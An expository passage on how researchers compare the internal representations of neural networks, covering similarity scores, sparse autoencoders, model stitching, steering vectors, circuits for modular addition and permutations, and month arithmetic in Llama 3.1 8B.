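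Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and gave the last layer only two dimensions so they could plot it. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This result is weaker than the theorem because the divergence between the networks' outputs was about 1.1, which is not small. It shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations, but not that networks with nearly the same outputs can.

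They also found a condition under which networks with similar outputs must have similar representations. They defined a stricter distance between outputs, which compares the log-probabilities of all labels, including unlikely ones. If two networks are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and the maximum dissimilarity is 1. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005, and even their two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to be informative. Wider networks came closer on artificial data, which suggests that large models may do better than the worst case.

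Whether the two networks in the truck example share the concept of a truck depends on one's theory of content. Both tell trucks from other things about equally well, so they share the concept if having it requires only this ability. Churchland identified content with position, so he would have to say that their concepts differ somewhat, since only one network places trucks next to horses.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

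Researchers have no ready-made labels for what is inside a network, so they must first find its features. The most popular method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Under this hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. The layer's state x is then a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is.

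A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover these directions from a large collection of states. In its simplest form it computes

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z has many more entries than x, one for each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

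where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the entries of z. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features, with λ setting the balance. Row j of Wₑ is the direction along which the autoencoder reads feature j, its encoder direction. Column j of W_d is the direction that it writes back when the feature is active, its decoder direction. The columns together form a dictionary. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features.

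There are two common ways to match the features of two dictionaries, one of which is activation correlation. The researcher runs the same texts through both networks, records how active each feature is at every word, and pairs the features whose activity rises and falls together. This works for any two networks that can process the same texts, which serve as the common reference for the comparison.

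The other way to match features is by decoder direction. The researcher computes the cosine between each direction in one dictionary and each direction in the other, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This makes sense only if the two dictionaries describe the same activation space, or if a map has already aligned one space with the other. In two separately trained networks, the first coordinate of one has no particular relation to the first coordinate of the other.

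In 2024, researchers combined the two methods. They paired the features of different language models by activation correlation and found that the paired decoder directions were arranged more similarly than randomly paired ones. Such a match is evidence that both networks contain directions that vary with the same texts and are related to one another in similar ways, but it does not show that either network uses those directions.

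Two autoencoders can learn different dictionaries of features from the same network. EleutherAI, a research organisation, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of its small language model Pythia 160m. It counted a feature as shared if its match in the other autoencoder had a cosine above 0.7 with it in both the encoder and the decoder directions. By this test, 53 per cent of the features were shared. This is far more than chance would produce, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But the other 47 per cent can't reflect a difference between networks, because both autoencoders were trained on the same one.

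The circle in the months network shows how such disagreements can arise. An autoencoder might describe the twelve points with three features, which peak in January, May and September. Rotating its directions by 60 degrees gives a second autoencoder, whose features peak in March, July and November. The rotation maps the twelve points onto one another, so if every month is equally frequent, the two autoencoders have exactly the same loss. The closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine of 0.5, so by EleutherAI's rule they share no features, although both describe the circle equally well.

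Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They built artificial states in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, with some features much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the states, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Two dictionaries that share their frequent features may therefore still disagree on rare ones, and a feature for deception may well be rare.

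Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while forcing every decoder direction to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used it to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions scored 0.88 for the restricted features and 0.90 for the normal ones. A nearly random direction can thus receive a convincing label, such as one for words about future events and deadlines. The researchers say that their restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones. This is somewhat too strong, because the fully trained ones were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing. Still, a good description of a feature is weak evidence that the model represents the thing described.

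### A random rotation between sibling networks

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one network to the activations of a sibling, a network with the same architecture and task but different random starting weights. The single-author study used two groups of small models. The first group were networks with about 104,000 parameters that computed how deeply sequences of brackets were nested and whether they were valid. The second were nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters.

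McCann measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average state, and negative for anything worse.

| Activations given to the autoencoder | Bracket networks | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling's, unchanged | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Sibling's, after a rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The rotation best fitted the sibling's states to the first network's states on the same batch of inputs, so the shared inputs were again the anchor. It was as large as a random rotation would be. For a rotation R in d dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·trace(R), where I is the identity and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance from the identity is about √(2d), or 32 when d = 512. The average distance for Pythia was 31.99. A more detailed test of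 the rotations' angles also found no difference from chance.

We would expect a random rotation if the random starting weights determine how each network's coordinates are oriented. This rotation explains why a label attached to a direction in one network is useless for the same direction in the other. Evidence that the networks have anything in common has to come from how well their states fit after rotation, not from the rotation's randomness, because the best rotation between two unrelated sets of points would look random too.

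The recovery in explained variance is limited evidence that the features match. McCann also gave the bracket networks' autoencoder random noise with the same mean, variances and correlations as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder can therefore score nearly as well on states that contain no features if their overall spread is right, and a rotation can correct the spread.

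Activation correlation is a better test. McCann ran the first network's autoencoder on both siblings' states and checked whether each feature was active at the same places in the text. For Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15 and 51 per cent of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers something that the two networks share. But in most layers, most features did not reach even this modest level, so the results don't fully support McCann's claim that feature dictionaries are universal up to rotation.

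Another of McCann's figures seems to contradict the rotation. A separate autoencoder trained on each Pythia model gave dictionaries whose decoder directions matched without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the siblings had the same features up to a random rotation, their decoder directions should differ by that rotation as well. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly turned direction would have a cosine of only about 0.16. (The cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, and the highest of 4,096 draws is typically between three and four standard deviations above zero.)

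McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders do not. A simpler explanation is that both autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoder directions didn't move far. If each direction keeps a cosine of c with a shared starting point, and the two drift in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is about c². McCann's value of 0.92 would require c to be about 0.96. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay near their starting points early in training, with cosines concentrated near 0.8 after a tenth of the training steps. A c of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is too low to explain McCann's value by itself. But McCann's directions may have moved less, because McCann used only about 65,000 word positions, compared with 500 million in the Korznikov experiments.

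This remains an inference, since McCann does not report how the autoencoders were initialised. An easy check would be to retrain them, giving each one different random starting weights. If the cosines fell to about 0.16, the original match would have come from the autoencoders' shared initial weights and would not be evidence about whether the two language models had learned the same features.

McCann also compared how much the bracket networks depend on each of ten components by replacing the component's output with its average. The intact networks had almost identical outputs, but even after McCann aligned their weights as closely as possible, the damage to one network predicted the damage to its sibling only moderately well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. With only ten components, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the siblings divide the computation among their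 components differently. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the study, acknowledges that nobody has yet repeated it on models with ten billion parameters or more.

### Stitching two networks together

Matching features by correlation or direction leaves out how the rest of the network uses them. Model stitching can test this. A researcher joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a map, usually a linear one. She trains only the map, then checks whether the combined network performs about as well as B did. If it does, B's late layers can use what A's early layers provide.

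In a related test on language models, cited by McCann, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps with an added constant between models of different sizes and used them to transfer autoencoders. Starting from the smaller model's translated autoencoder greatly reduced the training needed to produce one for the larger model. This supports the claim that the two models share many features up to such a map, though a translated autoencoder can be a useful starting point without translating every feature correctly.

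But two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they use different information, as Smith and colleagues reported in 2025. Suppose two networks learn to tell bananas from tomatoes using a training set in which every banana is yellow and every tomato is red. Network A relies on colour, and its middle layer holds +1 for yellow and −1 for red. Network B relies on shape, and its middle layer holds +1 for long and −1 for round. If the stitch passes A's numbers unchanged to B's later layers, the combined network will sort ordinary fruit without error. But it will classify a yellow tomato as a banana, while B on its own would classify it as a tomato.

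How the researcher trains the map also matters. If she trains it only to produce correct final answers, it may send A's states to any states from which B's late layers give those answers, including states that B never produces itself. A stricter method is to train the map to match B's own states on the same inputs. In the fruit example, even this would succeed, because colour and shape agree on every training picture. As with the mimic effect, only inputs that separate the two properties can reveal the difference.

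A pass therefore supports the limited claim that A's states contain the distinctions B's late layers need for this task, and that a linear map can put them in a form those layers can use. It is also evidence of shared structure to the extent that the map is simple and works on new inputs. It is only weak evidence of shared concepts. The early layers of the months network connect to the late layers of the pitches network without any adjustment, and this leaves open whether the combined network's answers are months or notes.

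### Moving a steering direction

Steering is a more specific test of how a model uses a direction. To make a steering vector v for sentiment, a researcher subtracts a model's average state on negative sentences from its average state on positive sentences. She then adds a multiple of this vector, αv, to the model's state as the model runs and observes the change in output. If she translates v into another model's space and adding it there changes the output in the same way, the late layers of the two models respond to the direction alike.

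McCann tried transferring vectors between networks without the translation step. The first group of bracket networks had been trained with identical, fixed input and output weights. A vector for nesting depth, made on one of these networks, worked almost equally well on the others, with 1.02 times the original effect at α = 2. It transferred because the fixed output weights act as a built-in anchor, reading depth from the same direction in every network. A vector for suppressing the "invalid" report needed about four times the dose on the other networks. At a low dose, a third vector, for the signal that a bracket closes, had no effect on the original network but reduced accuracy on the others by 0.183.

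The Pythia models had no weights in common. McCann made vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, using 20 sentences on each side of each contrast, and applied them unchanged to another Pythia model. They changed the second model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. These measurements are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which capture how much the output changed but not in which direction. They therefore don't establish McCann's interpretation that the transfer is "inverted", meaning that the vectors push the second model in the opposite direction. An arbitrary vector of the same length might have changed the second model's output just as much.

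The obvious next step is to rotate the vectors before applying them. According to the paper's abstract, one rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the experiments cover only unrotated vectors, and McCann's summary lists the effect of rotation among the predictions still to be tested. So the study shows that steering directions fail to transfer when the spaces aren't aligned, but it remains open whether they would transfer between these models after alignment.

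If a rotated vector did work, it would be stronger evidence of shared use than a stitch, because a stitch tests the whole state at once and can succeed however the network reaches the right answer. The strength of the evidence would still depend on which effects the researcher had checked. A vector made from 20 cheerful and 20 gloomy sentences might represent sentiment or an incidental difference in wording between the two sets, and it could transfer equally well in either case.

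In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate locating a representation and measuring its effects from saying what it means. In their view, two models could converge on the same internal distinction even if people had no concept for it. A steering direction that transfers between models is good evidence that researchers have located a representation and measured its effects. It could also persuade a researcher that two language models trained on similar text share a concept she can't yet name, but her confidence would rest partly on what she knows about the text. Transfer alone wouldn't be enough, because a vector that steers the months network towards winter would also steer the pitches network towards C, even though months and pitches are different concepts.

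## Networks that learn the same group

Researchers who match features between two language models rarely know in advance what the features should look like. Addition modulo n is easier to study, because its algebra is known exactly and researchers can work out what most of the weights do in small networks that learn it. Two networks that compute every sum correctly have learned the same formal structure, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether such networks compute the sums in the same way.

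### How a network adds on a circle

Power and colleagues saw the symbols of modular arithmetic fall on circles, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven other studies that report the same shape. On such a circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)),

where the whole number f is the circle's frequency. Going from a to a + 1 turns the point through f/n of a full circle. The circle of fifths, which places pitch k at 210k degrees, has n = 12 and f = 7. A frequency of −f gives the mirror image of f, so for n = 59 there are 29 different circles. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which of them a network adopts.

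A network usually has several circles. It gives each candidate answer c the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n),

where the sum runs over its frequencies, and it answers with the highest-scoring candidate. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer, so the circles agree there and mostly disagree elsewhere.

One circle would be enough in principle, but for n = 59 the correct answer would score 1 and the next-best candidate 0.994, a narrow margin. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. By the formula above, these frequencies together give the correct answer a score of 3 and no other candidate more than 1.94.

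McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed to put the correct answer comfortably ahead of the others grows only with the logarithm of n. By their bound, when n = 59, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other. The number a network uses also depends on how it was trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network trained with a modified learning rule relied on its leading frequencies, as an ordinarily trained network did, but distributed the computation over more of them.

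### Identical circles with a similarity of zero

Suppose one network has a single circle of frequency 17 and another has a single circle of frequency 27. Both frequencies occur in networks plotted in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). Since 17 × 12 = 204, which leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 59, the second network puts *a* where the first puts 12*a*. The two sets of 59 points coincide, and adding a number is a rotation on both circles, so the circles are isomorphic in every respect that matters for addition.

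A researcher who matches them by position will therefore pair 1 in the second network with 12 in the first, 2 with 24, and 5 with 1. She could also rotate or reflect one circle first, which gives 118 ways of matching the points that preserve all the distances. None of them is much help, because each pairs exactly one of the 59 numbers with itself. (A match has the form a → 12a + t or a → −12a + t, and each of these has a single solution for which both sides are equal.)

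If she pairs the states by input instead, 1 goes with 1, but the distances no longer match. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52 in the first network and 24 and 35 in the second. With this pairing, linear CKA, the standard score for similarity on shared inputs, works out to exactly zero.

Let row a of the matrix X be (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)), and let Y be the same matrix with f′ in place of f. Each column adds up to zero because the points are spread evenly around the circle, so the data are already centred. The numerator of linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖², and each of the four entries of YᵀX is a sum, over all a, of a product of two sinusoids. For two cosines, the product is

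cos(2πf′a/n) · cos(2πfa/n) = ½ cos(2π(f − f′)a/n) + ½ cos(2π(f + f′)a/n).

The sum of a cosine of frequency g over all a is n if g is a multiple of n and 0 otherwise. The products involving sines work the same way. So unless f′ = f or f′ = −f modulo n, all four entries of YᵀX are 0, and CKA is 0. If f′ = f, YᵀX is n/2 times the identity matrix, the numerator and denominator both equal n²/2, and CKA is 1. If f′ = −f, only the sign of one entry changes, so CKA is again 1.

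For networks with several circles of equal size, the same calculation gives

CKA = s/√(mm′),

where m and m′ are the numbers of circles and s is the number of frequencies they share, counting f and −f as the same. If two networks each choose three of the 29 frequencies at random, they share none about 71 per cent of the time, and their CKA is then zero.

Even the scores the networks give to the 59 candidate answers can have a CKA of zero. Two networks with a single circle each always rank the correct answer c first, but one ranks c ± 7 next and the other ranks c ± 24 next. The classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues built similarly agreed on the likely label but not on the order of the unlikely ones.

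Multiplying every angle by 12 maps the first circle onto the second, so going once around the first takes you twelve times around the second. This map is far from linear, and the best linear prediction of one network's states from the other's is no better than guessing the average. By the linear standard that researchers use to match features, the two networks have no features in common, even though they have the same algebra and the same geometry. A low similarity score on shared inputs therefore doesn't rule out a shared structure.

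### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that had learned addition modulo 113. Write x = 2πfa/n and y = 2πfb/n for the angles of the two numbers. The network appeared to add the angles by the textbook identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The result is the point on the same circle at the position of a + b. To compute it, the network has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot do this, but a transformer's attention can, because it computes from the tokens how much of each token's vector to pass on.

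Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the Clock and asked what would happen without attention. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. Model A passed on every token's vector in fixed proportions, and Model B had ordinary attention. Both learned circles and both answered perfectly, but Model A seemed to use a different procedure, which they named the Pizza:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
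2. Average the two points. The average is cos((x − y)/2) times the point at angle (x + y)/2, so it lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b.
3. Double the angle. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value.
4. Compare the result with each candidate's position on the circle.

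The scores of the two procedures differ by one factor:

Clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)
Pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The factor makes a single Pizza unreliable when the two numbers being added lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their average at the centre, although their sums differ, so a single Pizza can't distinguish them. No two of 59 points are exactly opposite, but the factor is below 0.03 for the pairs that come closest. A network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. With only one circle left, Model A's accuracy was 32.8 per cent.

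Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the procedures apart automatically. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine between a score's response to a small change in the vector for a and its response to a small change in the vector for b. The two responses are equal in the Pizza, which depends only on the sum of the vectors, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as in the Pizza.

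| | Model A (fixed proportions) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left in place | 91.4% | 100% |

On single circles of Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The two formulas share their main factor, and their correlation over all values of a, b and c is about 0.9, so the Clock formula would explain much of the variance even in a model that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75 per cent figure therefore does not mean that Model A was three quarters Clock.

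Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that networks with weak attention mostly learned Pizzas, while those with strong attention mostly learned Clocks. They concluded that small design changes can lead to qualitatively different algorithms. They also found that circles are less universal than the literature suggests. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, which nobody in this dispute has analysed in the same detail.

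### A common algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Their starting point was the input to single neurons, before ReLU. In the first layer of every architecture they tried, almost every neuron was what they call a simple neuron, whose input is

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

for some frequency f and phases φ and ψ. Neurons of different frequencies look different when someone plots them against a = 0, 1, 2 and so on. But if d is the number for which fd = 1 modulo n, then plotting them in steps of d turns every frequency into 1. For frequency 17 the step is 7, and for frequency 27 it is 35. After this relabelling, which is an automorphism of the group, neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and a network without attention look alike.

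The algorithm they propose is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number form a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

Since 59 is prime, it has no factors that give useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie next to one another on a circle. On the circle of frequency 17, one such set is 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. Each neuron is active only on a set of this kind, and sets from several circles overlap at the correct answer.

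Replacing the neurons of many networks with fitted sinusoids often left accuracy at 100 per cent, which supports this account. When n was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. The account fits less well for networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies instead of a number that grows with log n. In deeper transformers, layers after the first also contain terms in a + b, as in the Clock.

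McCracken and colleagues' claim is about strategy, which they compare to a graph-search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. They allow that "very different" circuits may carry out their template, so as of May 2025 the Clock and the Pizza could still be different circuits that follow the same strategy.

### The disc and the torus

By December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, including several members of the same team, were making the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer also have equivalent geometry. They sorted a layer's neurons into clusters by frequency and studied each cluster's joint input as a cloud of 59² = 3,481 points, one for each pair (a, b).

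Their theorem says which shapes are possible if every neuron in the group is simple. Take the input of neuron i to be cos(x + φᵢ) + cos(y + ψᵢ), with x and y again standing for the angles of a and b. Because cos(x + φ) = cos x cos φ − sin x sin φ, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, with weights that depend only on its phases. Two cases follow:

- If φᵢ = ψᵢ for every neuron, the weights on cos x and cos y are equal, and so are those on sin x and sin y. The whole cloud depends on two numbers, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y. It fills a disc.
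- If the two phases vary independently, all four numbers are needed. The cloud is a torus, a surface with one circle for a and another for b.

The disc is a linear projection of the torus, because adding the torus's first coordinate to its third, and its second to its fourth, gives the disc. The Clock's circle, where all pairs with the same sum share one point, cannot occur in either case.

The phases also determine whether a Pizza's weakness appears. With equal phases, the input of a neuron is

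cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2 + φ).

The factor cos((x − y)/2) is the same for every neuron in the group, so all of them respond weakly when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. With independent phases, the factor becomes cos((x − y + φ − ψ)/2), which differs between neurons. Some neurons then respond weakly to a given pair while others respond strongly, and averaging over many neurons removes the scores' dependence on a − b. A torus can therefore produce the Clock's scores without using attention to multiply.

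Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the theorem's assumptions in several ways. They downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons, and the point cloud was a disc. A network without attention that received the vectors for a and b side by side gave a torus, with about 25 per cent of the variance in each of four dimensions.

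They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.04 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.22 from the torus network's. Finally, they counted holes to distinguish a disc, which has none, from a circle, which has one loop, and a torus, which has two loops and an enclosed cavity. Both kinds of transformer mostly went from a disc in the first layer to a circle in later layers or in the scores.

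These results are strong evidence against the Clock as a description of the first layer. If attention had already added the angles, the networks' states would lie on a circle, but they fill a disc. The paper also says that both kinds of transformer are very close "under all metrics", which its own tables contradict. The distance between them on gradient symmetricity was 0.775, which is listed in the tables as a very strong difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that Zhong's measures only detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. That may be right, and it would help explain the difference, but the difference would remain. They also report that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contain the product terms of the Clock. The two designs therefore share most of their first-layer geometry, but their scores tend to respond differently to changes in the inputs.

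### Rearranging five objects

A similar dispute concerns groups in which order matters. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅, where ab means "do b, then a". Doing a first usually gives a different result.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that a network could use to multiply elements of any finite group. It uses a representation in the mathematical sense, which is separate from the sense in which a network represents a concept. A mathematical representation is a rule ρ that assigns a matrix to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For addition modulo n, the matrices are rotations and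 the trace is 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). Nanda's earlier algorithm is therefore a special case, in which each frequency f corresponds to one irreducible representation, meaning one that cannot be split into smaller ones.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. One was one-dimensional and recorded whether a rearrangement is even or odd, and the other was four-dimensional. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that encoded ρ(ab) for the four-dimensional representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. However, across 50 training runs with different random seeds, networks learned different sets of representations. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share a common family of features and circuits, and against strong universality, meaning that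 they learn the same features and circuits every time. Different irreducible representations occupy orthogonal subspaces, so the CKA between them is zero, as it is between circles of different frequency.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from the one-dimensional case. They found neurons that test simple facts, such as whether ab sends object 5 to place 1. This happens exactly when b sends object 5 to some place k and a moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The network can therefore give the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the number for the place from which a fills place 1 and subtracts the number for the place to which b sends object 5. If the result is zero, the two places are the same and the fact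 holds. The rearrangements that send object 5 to place 1 form a coset, and 25 facts of this kind identify any rearrangement.

In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron that did not follow the cosets of some subgroup left the accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also tested a prediction specific to their account. If only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, ReLU loses information by turning negative totals into zero, and replacing it with the absolute value should help. The replacement reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

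The scores alone could hardly have shown which algorithm a network uses, because the two algorithms give every candidate the same score apart from a constant. On the coset account, a network that gives its evidence equal weight counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place. In the four-dimensional representation, the trace for a rearrangement is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. For abc⁻¹, this is the same count minus one. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link of this kind. The theoretical results also leave the question open, because they concern weights built from representations, which are compatible with both accounts. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) establishes that the best-separated solutions for an idealised network have such weights, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026)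 considers arbitrary finite groups.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) connected the coset and representation explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The matrices of the four-dimensional representation permute five evenly spaced vectors b₁ to b₅ in the same way that the group permutes the five objects. Each neuron uses the projections of these vectors onto a fixed direction v, so the number for place k is v · bₖ. A neuron's input therefore takes one value per coset, as Stander and colleagues observed, and these values come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues claimed.

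Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Trying all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the check faster. The check based on their explanation was three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the S₅ networks. With the two earlier explanations alone, they could obtain no useful guarantee. This shows that the earlier explanations were incomplete, though parts of them may be right. The combined explanation also failed to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy for more than half of the networks.

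### Choosing a level of description

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. For the two kinds of transformer that learn addition modulo 59, the verdict changes as follows:

| What someone compares | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 sums | Same |
| Strategy of overlapping approximate cosets | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of first-layer states at one frequency | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
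| Response of the scores to changes in the two inputs | Usually different |
| Frequencies | Different from one training run to the next, even within one design |

Some of these levels are more informative than others, though none is the true one. Meeting the first row's standard means little, because every network that gives correct answers does so. The second row's standard is more informative because it excludes a network that had memorised the answers, which would have no circles or approximate cosets. It is still lenient, since most networks whose neurons follow a few sinusoids will meet it.

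The right level also depends on what the comparison is for. Which frequencies the networks use may not matter to a researcher who wants to know why they generalise to unseen sums. But if she wants to carry the label "responds most strongly to 0, 7 and 52" from one network to another, the frequencies need to match, and a common strategy is not enough. Claims that two networks have learned "the same algorithm" are therefore incomplete until the researcher says which differences she is ignoring.

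### What the tokens stand for

At each of these levels, researchers compare how networks combine tokens that have no use outside the table. As with the months and the pitches, nothing in the training data identifies the 59 tokens as numbers rather than, say, stops on a circular bus route. The table also doesn't make 8 greater than 7, since counting up eventually leads back to 0.

The same problem arises for networks that learn to rearrange objects. Wu and colleagues trained networks on the 60 even rearrangements of five objects and extracted from the weights a set of vectors that form the corners of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces. An icosahedron has 60 rotations, which combine by the same table as the rearrangements. A researcher who found that shape without knowing where the data came from could reasonably conclude that the network represents the rotations of a solid.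 No further measurement of the network would show her that the experimenter had meant rearrangements of five objects.

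## One adding mechanism for numbers, months and weekdays

A language model learns the names of the months from ordinary text, where people also write about August holidays and January sales. Its states therefore have many more connections that might determine what they represent than the states of small networks trained on addition tables. Yet Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B works out dates with the same few neurons it uses for plain sums.

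### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no shift or rotation of the axes splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two vary independently, as they might. A circle is irreducible because a point's position on one axis leaves only two possible positions on the other.

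A sparse autoencoder tends to describe a circle with many decoder directions, each close to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group alone. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the weekdays and months did too. The years of a century don't repeat, so a circle in activation space need not represent something that does.

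Engels and colleagues then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions about adding days or months. When they moved a model's state along the circle, the answer changed as they predicted, and they concluded that the circles were "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. But the experiment doesn't show how the model adds. The model might rotate the circle, as the months network does, or it might use the circle only to identify the weekday in the question and then calculate in some other way, since replacing Monday with Thursday would change the answer in both cases.

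### How Llama adds six months to August

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B does addition. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers up to 100. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. It also got 97 per cent of the plain sums right.

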